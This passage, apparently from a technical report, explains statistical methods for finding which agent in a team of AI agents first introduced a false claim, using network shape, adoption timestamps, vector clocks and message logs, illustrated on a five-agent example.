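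Between real agents, a link may also be stronger in one direction than the other. The earlier LangGraph example pointed to the manager only because of such an asymmetry, since the shape of a star alone gives no evidence that the manager was the source.

### Networks with loops

In a network with loops, the item can reach an agent by several routes. Each agent first received it by one of them, so these first routes form a tree, but the investigator doesn't know which tree.

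Shah and Zaman handle this with a second breadth-first heuristic. For each candidate, they assume that the item took a shortest route to every adopter, build a tree from those routes and calculate the candidate's rumour centrality on it. They can then apply the earlier correction for unequal numbers of contacts.

In simulations, a rumour spread to 400 nodes of a network with about 5,000. On a small-world network, which has mostly local links and a few long-distance ones, rumour centrality found the source in 16% of runs and the distance centre found it in 2%. On a map of the US power grid, rumour centrality found it in 3% of runs and the distance centre in 0%. Picking one of the 400 nodes at random would find it in 0.25% of runs. The correction for unequal contacts helped on networks with large hubs, but it made large errors more common on the small-world network and the power grid.

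Loops matter less when they are long. In their later paper, Shah and Zaman simulated rumours that reached 500 nodes of a sparse random network of 50,000, and the errors resembled those on regular trees. The area around any one node in such a network looks like a tree, so a cascade that has reached only 1% of the nodes rarely runs into a loop. Few agent teams are large and sparse enough for this to apply.

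The Jordan centre, another way to find the middle, is the node whose greatest distance to any adopter is smallest. This definition is the same with or without loops. In the five-agent example, B and D tie because each is at most two steps from every other agent, while A, C and E are each three steps from at least one other agent.

Jin and Wu credit the method to Zhu and Ying, who looked for the most probable history instead of adding up the probabilities of all histories. Zhu and Ying's spreading model allows adopters to recover, which makes the Jordan centre attractive for agents that may drop a claim. But a single remote adopter can move this centre. If E had passed the claim to a sixth agent, D alone would be the Jordan centre, while B and D would have equal rumour centrality.

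### Keeping several candidates

Since the best single guess is usually wrong, an investigator may prefer a list that contains the source with a stated probability. Statisticians call this a confidence set. In *Finding Adam in random growing trees*, Bubeck, Devroye and Lugosi (2014) found that the length needed does not have to depend on the size of the cascade.

In the main model, uniform attachment, each new adopter gets the item from a randomly chosen earlier adopter. The investigator sees the propagation tree without directions or times. This would fit a log that records which pairs of agents exchanged the item but not who sent it or when.

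Their simplest method scores each candidate by the size of its largest branch and keeps the K candidates with the lowest scores. In the five-agent tree, B scores 2, D scores 3 and the others score 4. The method works on large trees because a tree's early growth fixes the relative sizes of its branches. If the tree is cut between the first two adopters, each newcomer joins one side with a probability proportional to that side's current size. The two sides' shares therefore fluctuate at first and then settle, after which newcomers can hardly move the centre.

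The proof bounds the probability of two kinds of error. The source could score badly because one of its branches contains more than a fraction 1 − ε of the tree, which happens with probability at most 2ε. An adopter that arrived after the first K could also score well, which happens with probability at most K(1 − ε)^(K − 1). Bubeck and colleagues conclude that keeping 2.5 × ln(1/ε)/ε candidates misses the source with probability at most 4ε/(1 − ε) in a large tree. To keep that bound at 5%, ε has to be 1/81, which means keeping 890 candidates. This narrows the search greatly in a cascade of a million adopters but doesn't narrow it at all in a team of 45.

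Ranking the candidates by rumour centrality allows a much shorter list. Bubeck and colleagues proved that any method needs at least exp(c√ln(1/ε)) candidates for a miss rate of ε, for some constant c. This grows more slowly than any power of 1/ε. *Optimal root recovery for uniform attachment trees and d-regular growing trees* (Addario-Berry, Fontaine and colleagues, 2024) proves that a list of this form, with a different constant, is also long enough, both for uniform attachment and for regular trees. These theorems describe how the list grows as the permitted miss rate falls, but an investigator would need the constants to work out how many agents to keep.

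The lower limit comes from cascades in which the item first passes along a chain of single agents and then spreads widely from the far end, so the source looks like an unimportant agent at the edge. Such histories are rare in the uniform attachment model, but AI agents may produce them more often. If the source seldom spreads items and passes this one on only once, to a much more active teammate, it will look like a minor recipient.

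The list must also be longer if popular adopters attract more of the spread. In the preferential attachment model, each newcomer gets the item from an earlier adopter, chosen with probability proportional to that adopter's number of links. Bubeck and colleagues showed that the number of candidates in this model must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε. Khim and Loh note that no list of fixed length is enough on a line.

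The most practical method for agent teams comes from Crane and Xu (2020), in *Inference on the History of a Randomly Growing Tree*. They criticise the theoretical list lengths as too conservative to be useful and instead use the observed tree to compute each candidate's posterior probability of being the source. They add candidates to the list, most probable first, until the probabilities sum to the desired confidence, and they include any that tie with the last one. They proved that if the growth model is right, the list contains the source at least as often as stated, for a tree of any size.

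For the posteriors in the table above, this procedure gives a 70% set of B and D. Because there are so few adopters, the 90% set also includes A and C, and the 95% set includes all five agents.

All these results assume that the investigator sees only links that carried the item. In practice, the investigator will also see other links, such as those between agents that talked about something else. Devroye, Lugosi and Maitra (2026), in *Finding Adam in noisy trees*, proved that a list of fixed length still suffices if someone adds random links to a uniform attachment tree, as long as the average number of added links per node grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of nodes. Their method discards nodes with few links, takes the largest connected piece that remains and ranks its nodes by the size of their largest branch. They call this score Jordan centrality, but it is unrelated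 to the distance-based Jordan centre above. An all-to-all team is far outside this limit because the number of links per agent grows as fast as the team.

### Two snapshot estimators from 2026

Huber and Kaaser (2026), in *Finding Patient Zero via Low-Dimensional Geometric Embeddings*, describe each node by its distances to all the adopters, compress these lists into a few coordinates and pick the node closest to the adopters' centre of gravity. They simulated independent cascades on random networks, typically with 10,000 nodes and ten contacts per node. The true source ranked best when the network had just enough links to hold together, and its rank worsened as the network became denser. The compression did little harm once the number of coordinates approached the logarithm of the number of nodes. They report ranks as a fraction of the network's size, so a rank of 0.01 among 10,000 nodes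 would still put the source in about 100th place.

*PDSL* (Wang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to estimate a probability distribution over sources, because different sources can produce identical snapshots. The neural network also simulates how the item would spread from these sources and uses the result to refine the estimate. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on simulated cascades in five networks and on two datasets of real cascades. The method learns from past cascades, which a newly assembled agent team will not have.

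### Which agent teams have an informative shape?

Hierarchies of managers, sub-managers and workers are trees, so the counting argument applies to them if the investigator corrects for unequal contacts. The shape helps most when the item has reached only part of the hierarchy.

The source is even easier to find in a one-way pipeline, although a two-way line is the worst case in Shah and Zaman's theory. An item in a one-way pipeline cannot move upstream, so the adopter furthest upstream must be the source, as long as the item entered only once and the source still holds it.

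All-to-all debates and group chats carry almost no shape information. If every agent reads every other agent and all the links are alike, swapping two adopters changes neither the network nor the snapshot, so the snapshot is equally likely whichever of them was the source. With ten adopters and equal priors, each has a posterior of 10%. The breadth-first heuristic also produces a tie, because every candidate becomes the centre of an identical star. The five-agent debates of Yan and colleagues and the group chat of the AI Village both have this layout. Errors also spread through a group chat so quickly that there may soon be no non-adopters left to rule out as the source.

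Shape can still help when combined with other knowledge. Suppose the five agents do belong to a larger regular tree and only B and E can read e-mail from outside. If the claim came in by e-mail, the source must be B or E, and the 12 orders for B against 2 for E give B a posterior of 86%.

A snapshot can also show that an assumption is wrong. If A, C, D and E hold the claim but B does not, the claim cannot have spread among them in the way the model assumes, because every route between A, C and D goes through B. Either B adopted the claim and later dropped it, B relayed it without adopting it, the monitor missed B's adoption, or the claim entered the team at more than one point. Rumour centrality is not defined for a disconnected set of adopters, so the investigator has to read B's files before calculating anything.

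## How do a few timestamps narrow the source, and what if the clocks are wrong?

In the five-agent example, E has the earliest of the three recorded times, but counting the possible orders favoured B. To use the times properly, we need to know how long a claim takes to cross a link. Suppose the investigator has measured this on the team's ordinary messages and found an average of 10 seconds with a standard deviation of 2 seconds.

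Every candidate then implies a start time. If D was the source, the claim needed about 10 seconds to reach E and about 20 to reach A and C. E's record therefore puts the start at 20 seconds, A's puts it at 20 and C's at 21, so the three records agree. They disagree badly for every other candidate:

| Candidate | Start implied by E's time | Start implied by A's time | Start implied by C's time |
|---|---|---|---|
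| A | 0 | 40 | 21 |
| B | 10 | 30 | 31 |
| C | 0 | 20 | 41 |
| D | 20 | 20 | 21 |
| E | 30 | 10 | 11 |

*Source Detection in Complex Networks* (Zhan, Ke and colleagues, 2026) reviews a method that picks the candidate whose implied start times vary least, which here is D. This method ignores that some records share part of their route, and it gives no probabilities. The Gaussian estimator improves on both. Researchers developed and tested all the estimators in this section on simulated networks and disease outbreaks, not on AI agents.

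### The Gaussian estimator

Pinto, Thiran and Vetterli (2012), in *Locating the Source of Diffusion in Large-Scale Networks*, derived the rule most likely to identify the source correctly on a tree. They assume that all candidates are equally likely beforehand, that every adopter passes the item on to all its other contacts, and that link delays are independent and follow the same normal (Gaussian) distribution with known mean μ and variance σ².

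A single adoption time cannot narrow down the source, because the time when the item entered is unknown and any candidate would fit with a suitable start time. The investigator therefore chooses one observer as the reference and subtracts its adoption time from those of the others, which cancels the start time. K observers give K − 1 differences, which form the vector d.

If s was the source, the expected difference for observer k is

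```
μ_s(k) = μ × (links from s to k − links from s to the reference)
```

The actual difference is the total delay from s to k minus the total delay from s to the reference. Any links that both routes use cancel out. On a tree, the links that remain are exactly those between the reference and k, so the variance of the difference does not depend on s. Two differences are correlated if their routes from the reference share links, because the delays on those links enter both differences with the same sign. The covariance matrix Λ is therefore

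```
Λ(k,k) = σ² × links between the reference and k
Λ(k,i) = σ² × links that the routes from the reference to k and to i share
```

The candidates differ only in the differences they predict. The likelihood of s is proportional to exp(−Q/2), where

```
Q(s) = (d − μ_s)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ (d − μ_s)
```

is the squared distance between the observed and the expected differences, scaled by how much they normally vary. The estimator picks the candidate with the smallest Q. Pinto and colleagues write the rule as maximising μ_sᵀ Λ⁻¹ (d − μ_s/2), which gives the same answer because the part of Q that contains only d is equal for all candidates. If the priors differ, the investigator should minimise Q(s) − 2 ln P(s) instead.

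For the five agents, with E as the reference, the observed differences are 10 seconds for A and 11 for C. The routes from E to A and from E to C each have three links and share two, E–D and D–B. With σ² = 4, the covariance matrix is [[12, 8], [8, 12]].

| Candidate | Expected differences (A, C) | Q |
|---|---|---|
| D | (10, 10) | 0.15 |
| E | (30, 30) | 38.15 |
| B | (−10, −10) | 42.15 |
| A | (−30, −10) | 138.15 |
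| C | (−10, −30) | 148.15 |

The timestamps therefore change the answer from B to D. E was the first of the three observers to adopt, but if it had been the source, A and C should have adopted about 30 seconds later, not 10.

### Is the answer really that certain?

A gap of 38 in Q makes D about 180 million times as likely as E. That ratio is not credible, because it depends on the assumption that delays almost never stray far from 10 seconds. If the standard deviation were 10 seconds instead of 2, the same formula would give posterior probabilities of 50% for D, 23% for E and 21% for B.

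The choice of source also depends on the mean time per link. If a link took 3.5 seconds on average, E would predict differences of 10.5 seconds and fit almost perfectly, with a Q of 0.125 against 5.025 for D. So an investigator who does not know how fast the team passes claims on cannot use these three times to choose between D and E. That speed has to be measured on the same team, because agents on different models can take very different times to answer.

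O'Connor, Jess and colleagues (2025) note in *Observer-Based Source Localization in Tree Infection Networks via Laplace Transforms* that the normal distribution is the only delay distribution with a known explicit formula for the joint distribution of the observers' times. Pinto and colleagues justify assuming normal delays in large networks with few observers, where each time is the sum of many delays and such sums are approximately normal. That argument is weak for a team where routes have two or three links. A normal distribution also allows negative delays, so it makes sense only if the mean delay is much larger than the standard deviation.

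O'Connor and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing Laplace transforms, which are easy to calculate for many delay distributions. They report accurate results on simulated trees and a river network.

### Looking for the most probable history

*Information Source Detection with Limited Time Knowledge* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2019) replaces normally distributed delays with the round-by-round susceptible–infected model. The exact likelihood of a candidate source is a sum over every set of adoption times that the unobserved agents could have had. The method uses only the largest term of that sum, which is the probability of the most likely complete history that agrees with the recorded times. It then names the candidate for which this probability is highest.

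On a tree, this amounts to finding the history with the smallest total delay. The algorithm starts with the outermost observers and works back towards the candidate. It gives each unobserved agent the latest adoption time that still leaves one round for every onward link. If an observer would have to adopt before its recorded time, the candidate cannot be the source.

In the example, with rounds of one second and a propagation probability of one tenth, the average wait is ten seconds. A and C can't be the source because they adopted after E. If E was the source, D adopted at 38 seconds at the latest and B at 39, and the four delays add up to 12 seconds. The delays add up to 14 seconds if D was the source and 27 if B was, so the method selects E, which has the smallest total.

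The shortcut goes wrong here because E's best history is only 1.23 times as probable as D's, and D has many more histories that are nearly as probable. Summing over all histories, with every start time equally probable beforehand, gives D a posterior of 51%, E 45% and B 4%. D still comes first, as with the Gaussian estimator, but only narrowly.

Liu and colleagues proved that on a tree their method always finds the source if the source is one of the observers. But the same proof implies that the method names the earliest observer whenever the recorded times are consistent with that observer being the source, even if the item came from an unobserved neighbour. If links are slow compared with the length of a round, the times usually are consistent with this, and the method is then little better than naming the earliest observer.

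Their formula for an infinitely long line supports this. If a tenth of the nodes are observers, naming the earliest observer as the source is right 10% of the time. The path-based method is right 22% of the time if a node has a one-half probability of passing the item on in each round, but only 11% of the time if that probability is one tenth.

Choosing a round length also means assuming a shortest possible delay. With rounds of ten seconds, E adopted the claim in round 3 and A in round 4. A claim cannot cross three links in one round, so E is ruled out and the method identifies D as the source. This argument suits AI agents because an agent needs some time to read a message and write its own. If every agent in the team needs at least four seconds to do this, a claim from E could not have crossed the three links to A in ten. The investigator needs to know only the shortest delay, not the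 rest of the distribution, but the argument is only as reliable as the clocks.

In simulations on four general networks, the path-based method did at least as well as the Gaussian estimator and the earliest-observer rule in almost all cases. Its advantage was clearest on the two sparser networks. However, the simulated delays followed the model that the path-based method assumes, which put the Gaussian estimator at a disadvantage.

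### Whose adoption times are worth recording?

More observers do not always help. O'Connor and colleagues remove the observers from a tree, which breaks it into regions of unobserved agents. If the source is unobserved, it must lie in a region next to the earliest observer, and only observers bordering such a region provide information about it. Suppose a sixth agent, F, could hear only from A. Once the investigator knows A's adoption time, F's time adds nothing about which unobserved agent was the source. F's record is still useful if A's clock is in doubt, because a recorded adoption by F before A would reveal the error.

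*Locating Contagion Sources in Networks with Partial Timestamps* (2014) found in simulations that the times of early adopters are the most useful. Each further link adds random delay, so late times are weaker evidence of where the item began.

The position of the observers also matters. *Observer Placement for Source Localization* (Spinelli, Celis and Thiran, 2016) starts with the simple case in which delays do not vary. Two candidates are indistinguishable if they would produce the same differences between the observers' times. If only A and C are observers in the five-agent team, they adopt simultaneously whether the source is B, D or E. The candidates fall into three groups, {A}, {C} and {B, D, E}, and with equal priors the chance of naming the source correctly is three in five. With A and E as observers, only B and C are indistinguishable, and the chance rises to four in five. With A,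 C and E, every candidate would produce a different pattern.

Adoption times alone cannot show whether an item came from an unobserved agent with a single contact or from that contact, even if delays vary. The agent's one link delays the item equally for everyone else, and because the start time is unknown, this delay cannot be told apart from a later start. For the same reason, adoption times alone cannot show whether an item came from a web page that only one agent read or from that agent. In a group chat where all links are alike, the unobserved agents are all indistinguishable from one another, so the investigator needs the times of all agents but one.

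Finding the best set of observers for a given budget is NP-hard, so Spinelli and colleagues add observers one at a time. When delays vary little, they choose the observer that most improves the chance of telling candidates apart. When delays vary a lot, they also spread the observers evenly, because a distant observer's time is too noisy to separate two neighbouring candidates.

Pinto and colleagues measured how many observers their estimator needs to find the source 90% of the time in networks of 100 nodes. In a network with large hubs, it needed 18% of the nodes when the observers were the best-connected ones and 41% when they were chosen at random. In random networks without such hubs, it needed 32–34% of the nodes when they were the best-connected and 44–49% when they were chosen at random. They also applied the estimator to a cholera outbreak in South Africa. With a random 20% of communities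 as observers, the estimate was on average less than four links from the first community to report a case, which may not have been the true source.

They also proved that the estimate improves quickly if the same source starts several independent cascades, because the random delays average out. This could help find a compromised agent that sends more than one malicious item. Recording every agent's adoption time is easier in a small team, so where observers are placed matters more when a cascade reaches agents that other organisations run.

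### Loops and overloaded agents

In a network with loops, Pinto and colleagues build a shortest-route tree for each candidate, as Shah and Zaman do, so each candidate usually has its own covariance matrix Λ_s. Zhan and colleagues point out that the investigator then has to use the full Gaussian likelihood, which means minimising Q(s) + ln det Λ_s. Pinto and colleagues use a simpler score for such networks, but it leaves out terms that differ between candidates.

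A single tree also tends to overestimate arrival times, because the item arrives by whichever route is fastest. More data may not correct this. In *Locating Contagion Sources in Networks with Partial Timestamps*, more arrival times did not help the Gaussian method on a small-world network, probably because the item's real route differed too much from the assumed tree.

All these methods need adoption times to increase with distance from the source. *Nonlinear dynamics of information overload* (Czajkowski and Paluch, 2026) studies what happens when that relationship weakens because nodes receive too much at once. In its model, a node with k adopting neighbours takes the item from each of them with probability β/k^α in each round. When α is zero, there is no overload. The higher α is, the less likely each neighbour is to pass the item on when many have adopted it.

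Suppose β is 1, so that a node with a single adopting neighbour is certain to adopt in the next round. A node with three adopting neighbours has only a 70% chance of adopting in that round if α is 1, and a 30% chance if α is 2. Two observers at the same distance from the source can therefore adopt at different times just because one has more adopting neighbours.

Czajkowski and Paluch tried to find the source by correlating the observers' adoption times with their distances from each candidate. This method does not require the average delay, but without it, D and E tie in the five-agent example with a correlation of 0.997, because E's distances fit equally well if the claim travels faster. On three real and two synthetic types of network, the method's precision fell as overload increased. It worked better on denser networks when there was no overload, but on sparser ones when overload was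 strong.

Nobody has repeated this with AI agents, but there are signs that exposure changes their delays too. Xie and colleagues estimated the lowest propagation probability in the team where every agent reads every other, which is consistent with overload. The S-shaped response that Banerjee and Moghaddas found has the opposite effect near its threshold. In either case, an agent's adoption time depends on how many adopters it hears from as well as its distance from the source.

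### When E's clock is 20 seconds slow

Suppose E's clock ran 20 seconds slow. E actually adopted at 50 seconds, not 30, and the corrected differences are −10 for A and −9 for C. If B were the source, the expected differences would be (−10, −10), so B's Q is 0.15, while D's rises to 38.15. B now appears to be the source as clearly as D did before.

The quality of the fit didn't reveal the clock error, because D fits the wrong time exactly as well as B fits the right one. Moving the source from B to D brings it one link closer to E and one link further from A and C, which changes the differences by 20 seconds, and this happens to be the size of the clock error. If B was the source and E's clock was only 10 seconds slow, the recorded differences would be 0 and 1, and B and D would both have a Q of at least 9. That should make an investigator suspicious, because the true source has a Q that high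 only about 1% of the time when the clocks are right.

If every clock is wrong by the same amount, the error cancels along with the start time, so only disagreement between clocks matters. The estimator can allow for this. Suppose each agent's clock has an independent error with a standard deviation of τ. The reference's error enters every difference, so we add τ² to every entry of Λ, and another τ² to each diagonal entry for the other observer's own error. With τ at 10 seconds, the original times give D a posterior of 62%, E 19% and B 17%, which reflects the uncertainty much better than odds of 180 million to one.

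Measuring the error is better still, and ordinary messages are enough, even ones unrelated to the false claim. Suppose D sends a message at 100 seconds by its own clock and E logs its arrival at 81. A message cannot arrive before it is sent, so E's clock must be at least 19 seconds behind D's. E replies at 90 by its own clock and D logs the reply at 112, so E's clock can be at most 22 seconds behind.

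### What does an agent's timestamp record?

Computers that synchronise their clocks over a network usually agree to within a fraction of a second. In a team of AI agents, large timing errors are more likely to come from what the log records than from the clocks. If a language model writes a time in its notes without looking it up, that time can be made up.

Many logs record when an agent finished an output, not when it received the message that prompted it. Suppose E runs on a slower model and takes ten seconds longer per answer than A and C. If we count from the start of each answer, the differences in the example become 20 and 21 seconds. E's Q is then 9.15 and D's is 11.15, so E is narrowly the best match, but neither fits well. Memory files that agents update only every 40 actions, as in the AI Village, can lag much further behind.

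Queues cause real delays rather than errors in the timestamps. A message may wait until the receiving agent finishes a long task, and the wait can far exceed the 2-second standard deviation in the example. Delays on different links may also not be independent. If an agent sends the same output to three teammates, the time it spent writing delays all three messages. The covariance then depends on which agent was the source, and the investigator again needs the full likelihood.

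Some systems collect messages and deliver them in batches. Delivery once a minute delays each message by 0 to 60 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 17 seconds if messages arrive evenly. Agents that receive the same batch may also appear to adopt at the same time, whatever order the messages were sent in.

In teams that take strict turns, the schedule can matter more than distance. Suppose the five agents act repeatedly in the order A, B, C, D, E, and D introduces a claim at step 4. If every agent adopts it at the first opportunity, E does so at step 5, B at step 7, C at step 8 and A at step 11. A and C are equally far from D, but A adopts three steps later because its turn in the second round came before B had the claim. An investigator who knows the schedule can calculate the adoption steps for every candidate source and use them in place of distances.

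When an observer has no recorded time, Zhan and colleagues distinguish between an item that had not reached it by the end of monitoring and a record that was lost. If E was working normally and had not adopted the item by 60 seconds, that would be strong evidence against D or E as the source. A gap in E's log would not be evidence either way about whether E had adopted it.

### Order without clocks

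Investigators can avoid clock errors by relying on the order of events instead of timestamps. In 1978, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined a relation called happened-before for systems without a common clock. Event a happened before event b if both took place at the same agent and a came first, or if a was the sending of a message and b was its receipt. If a happened before b and b happened before c, then a happened before c. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other, even if their timestamps differ.

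Lamport's method for tracking this order gives each agent a counter that goes up with every event. Each message carries the sender's count, and the receiver raises its counter above that number. An event that happened before another always has the lower number, but a lower number doesn't prove that an event happened before another, since concurrent events can also have different numbers.

Vector clocks, introduced in the 1980s, remove this ambiguity. Each agent keeps a counter for every agent in the team, adds one to its own counter at each event, and attaches all the counters to each message it sends. The receiver sets each of its counters to the higher of its current value and the value in the message, then adds one to the counter for itself. Event A happened before event B exactly when none of A's counters is higher than B's and at least one is lower.

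Suppose D was the source, told E and then B, and B told A and then C. Counting each sending and each receipt as one event, with adoption on receipt, the counters for A, B, C, D and E at the moment of adoption are:

```
D adopts   (0, 0, 0, 1, 0)
E adopts   (0, 0, 0, 2, 1)
B adopts   (0, 1, 0, 3, 0)
A adopts   (1, 2, 0, 3, 0)
C adopts   (0, 3, 1, 3, 0)
```

An investigator who has only the lists of A, C and E can still find the source. A's list has a zero for E, which means nothing E did had reached A, so A's claim cannot have come from E. E's list has zeros for A, B and C, which rules them out in the same way, and only D remains. This holds even if E's clock is 20 seconds or 20 hours slow.

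The result is clear because the agents exchanged no other messages. In a busy team, almost every counter soon rises above zero, and the investigator needs a full message log to check which messages could have carried the claim. The happened-before relation also shows only that one event could have influenced another. If B and D had exchanged messages in both directions before either adoption was observed, order alone might leave both as candidates. The lengths of the delays could still favour one of them, so clock times are worth keeping alongside the counters.

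Order is also unreliable when information travels outside the logged messages. In Lamport's example, a person enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who enters a second request on another. The system can give the second request an earlier timestamp because it has no record of the call. A shared file causes the same problem in a team of agents. If B writes the claim to the file and A reads it, their vector clocks show the two adoptions as concurrent unless the system treats the write as sending a message and the read as receiving one.

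## What does a full message log add?

A full message log shows when each message went out, so the investigator no longer has to guess how long a claim took to cross a link. Suppose the platform that relays the five agents' messages kept such a log, and it contains seven entries:

```
22 s   B → D
25 s   D → B
28 s   D → E
36 s   B → A
37 s   B → C
45 s   E → D
50 s   A → B
```

Network scientists call a record like this a temporal network, because each link exists only when an agent uses it. A claim can spread through it only along a time-respecting path, a chain of messages in which each is sent after the previous one has arrived.

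### Who could have reached the others in time?

The log rules out three of the five agents. C sent no messages. A sent its only message to B at 50 seconds, and no agent sent anything after that, so a claim that started with A could have reached only B. E sent its only message to D at 45 seconds, and D sent nothing afterwards, so a claim that started with E could have reached only D.

B could have reached D at 22 seconds, E at 28 (through D), A at 36 and C at 37. D could have reached B at 25 seconds and E at 28, and then A and C through B. So the source is B or D, if the claim entered through one agent and travelled only in these messages.

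This argument requires only the log and the fact that all five agents hold the claim, so it works without adoption times. *Finding Patient Zero in Temporal Contact Networks* (Brack, Sterchi and colleagues, 2026) narrows down the candidates this way before applying any other method. The argument would rule out no candidates on a static map, because every agent in the tree can reach every other.

Suppose each message from an adopter to a non-adopter has the same probability β of leading to adoption. If B was the source, B's messages to D, A and C and D's message to E must all have led to adoption. If D was the source, D's messages to B and E and B's messages to A and C must all have done so. Each explanation requires four adoptions, so each has a likelihood of β⁴ and, with equal priors, a posterior probability of 50%. They differ only in whether the claim travelled in B's message to D at 22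 seconds or in D's reply at 25 seconds. If B is three times as likely to accept a claim from D as D is to accept one from B, the probability that D was the source rises to 75%.

From the three adoption times alone, the Gaussian estimator made D more than a billion times as likely as B. Because it assumed about ten seconds for every link, it could account for E adopting before A and C only by placing the source closer to E. The log shows a simpler reason for the order, which is that B wrote to D at 22 seconds but did not write to A and C until 36 and 37 seconds. The estimator had attributed this delay in sending to distance. Once the sending times are known, the adoption times no longer favour either candidate. E adopted two seconds after D's message, and A and C adopted four seconds after B's, and these delays are the same whether B or D was the source.

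Knowing how fast the agents work could still show whether B or D was the source. If B was the source, D had only six seconds to read B's message and write to E. If D needs at least seven seconds for that, the source must be D. The time the claim entered also matters slightly, because B must have held it by 22 seconds and D by 25. If the claim was equally likely to enter at any moment in the minute before D's reply, the probability that D was the source is 51%.

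### How reliable is the elimination?

The elimination depends on the order of the messages, so coarse timestamps can undo it. If the log recorded times only to the minute and all seven messages went out in the same minute, their order would be unknown. A and E would become candidates again, and the log would exclude only C, which sent nothing.

Two experiments tested how much the precision of contact times matters, using simulated infections on a record of sexual contacts in Brazil. Antulov-Fantulin, Lančić and colleagues (2014), in *Identification of Patient Zero in Static and Temporal Networks*, shuffled the contact times within windows of a fixed length. Short windows made the source only slightly harder to find, but the difficulty grew as the windows got longer. Braunstein and Ingrosso (2016), in *Inference of causality in epidemics on temporal contact networks*, sorted about two years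 of contacts into 10 to 25 equal intervals and found that this worked far worse than using the exact times. A log for a team of agents should therefore record message times as precisely as the platform allows.

Only large clock errors would change the result in the example. E could be the source only if it sent its message, logged at 45 seconds, before D wrote to B at 25 seconds, so the clocks would have to disagree by more than 20 seconds. A missing entry is a greater risk, because a single unlogged message can make an eliminated agent a possible source again. If every candidate is eliminated, either the log is incomplete or the claim entered in more than one place.

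In a group chat, a log can help narrow down the source when a snapshot can't, because the source must have posted before any other agent adopted the claim. If only three of ten agents had posted before the first such adoption, the source is one of those three.

### Explaining the cascade with as few messages as possible

A busy log usually leaves many candidates for the source. The methods that rank them come from research on epidemics, and most combine the log with one snapshot from the end of the outbreak.

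The temporal Steiner tree method needs the fewest assumptions. In *Reconstructing an Epidemic Over Time*, Rozenshtein, Gionis and colleagues (2016) assume only that shorter routes are more likely than longer ones. For each candidate source, they look for the smallest tree of messages that contains a time-respecting path from the candidate to every adopter. The candidate with the smallest tree is the best guess.

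Finding the smallest tree is NP-hard, so in practice the method takes the path with the fewest messages from the candidate to each adopter, merges these paths and counts each message once. The merged tree for B has four messages, which are those to D, E, A and C. The tree for D also has four, because the paths to A and C share the message from D to B. If we added up the path lengths without merging, we would get five for B and six for D, and wrongly prefer B.

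The method doesn't require the transmission probability β. This is useful for agents because β varies so much between teams. But the method leaves out the agents that read the claim and did not adopt it.

### Tracking each agent's probability

Rocha and Masuda (2015), in *Individual-based approach to epidemic processes on arbitrary dynamic contact networks*, do use the non-adopters. In their individual-based approximation, a candidate starts with a probability of 1 of holding the claim and everyone else with 0. The method then goes through the log in order and updates the probabilities:

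```
S_v(t) = S_v(t−1) × Π (1 − β × (1 − μ) × I_u(t−1))
```

S_v is the probability that agent v has not yet adopted the claim, I_u is the probability that agent u currently holds it, and μ is the probability that an adopter drops it in one time step. The product runs over every agent u that writes to v at time t.

If β is 0.5, μ is 0 and B is the candidate, D has a 50% probability of holding the claim after the message at 22 seconds. E's probability then becomes 25%, and A's and C's become 50% each. When E writes back to D at 45 seconds, the formula raises D's probability from 50% to 56%. This is a mistake, because E can only have got the claim from D.

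Dynamic message passing removes this echo. Lokhov, Mézard and colleagues (2013), in *Inferring the origin of an epidemic with a dynamic message-passing algorithm*, developed it for static networks, and Koher, Lentz and colleagues (2018), in *Contact-based model for epidemic spreading on temporal networks*, extended it to contacts that change over time. It tracks a probability for each direction of each link:

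```
θ_uv(t+1) = θ_uv(t) − β × I_uv(t)     if u writes to v at time t
S_v(t)    = S_v(0) × Π θ_uv(t)
```

Here θ_uv is the probability that u has not yet passed the claim to v. I_uv is the probability that u holds the claim and has not yet passed it to v, calculated as if v could not pass anything on. Under that condition E can't have received the claim through D, so E's reply leaves D's probability at 50%. If the map of who has ever messaged whom is a tree, as it is for the five agents, each agent's probability is exact.

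### Why multiplying the probabilities misleads

Both methods calculate the likelihood of the whole snapshot by multiplying the probabilities of the agents' observed states. Brack and colleagues call this a factorised likelihood. It would be correct if the agents' states were independent of one another once we know the source.

The agents' states aren't independent, so multiplying their probabilities can give the wrong posterior. If B is the source, the exact probabilities for D, E, A and C are 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2, and their product is 1/32. If D is the source, the probabilities for B, E, A and C are 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and their product is 1/64. B therefore gets a posterior of 67%, although the correct answer is 50%. The message from D to B can fail only once, but the product counts that risk three times, for B, A and C, while it counts the risk for the message from B to D only twice.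 With β at one tenth, the same error raises B's posterior to 91%. The echo in the individual-based approximation affects both candidates equally here, so the approximation produces the same figures.

Better estimates for the individual agents can't fix this. Monte Carlo mean-field, a method from *Active querying approach to epidemic source detection on contact networks* (2023), estimates each agent's probability from simulated outbreaks. This avoids the echo and doesn't require a tree, but the method still multiplies the probabilities in the same way. Lokhov and colleagues tried accounting for correlations between pairs of nodes and found no improvement.

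Such methods can still rank candidates usefully. On a network of 113 conference delegates, Rocha and Masuda found the source of a simulated outbreak in more than 20% of cases for most combinations of β and μ. They compared this with a random guess among all delegates, which would be right 0.9% of the time. That comparison overstates the method's advantage, because a snapshot already rules out everyone who was never infected.

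### Matching simulated outbreaks

We can avoid the multiplication by simulating whole cascades. In its simplest form, simulation matching runs many cascades from each candidate through the recorded contacts and counts how often the result exactly matches the observed snapshot. If the priors are equal, each candidate's share of the matches is its posterior probability. With β at one half, cascades from B and from D each reach all five agents in one run out of 16, so this method correctly finds a tie.

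Exact matches soon become too rare. A team of 45 agents has about 35 trillion possible snapshots, even if agents never drop a claim. Antulov-Fantulin and colleagues therefore also count near matches, in what they call the soft margin estimator. They measure the similarity φ between two snapshots by dividing the number of agents that adopted in both by the number that adopted in at least one. A simulated outbreak then counts with the weight

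```
exp(−(φ − 1)² / a²)
```

so a perfect match has a weight of 1, and a smaller a makes the method stricter. Near matches can distort the answer. With a at 0.5, B gets 53% in the example, because cascades from B are more likely than cascades from D to reach exactly three of the five agents.

Simulation can handle any spreading rule a programmer can write down, including thresholds or agents with different β. This matters for AI agents, whose behaviour often doesn't fit the standard models. However, Antulov-Fantulin and colleagues found that once outbreaks fill a small static network, those from different sources look almost identical. Agent teams are often small and errors can reach every member within a few steps, so an investigator would need an early snapshot.

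### Belief propagation

Belief propagation estimates when each agent adopted the item, rather than testing candidate sources one at a time. An agent that already held the item before the first contact is the source.

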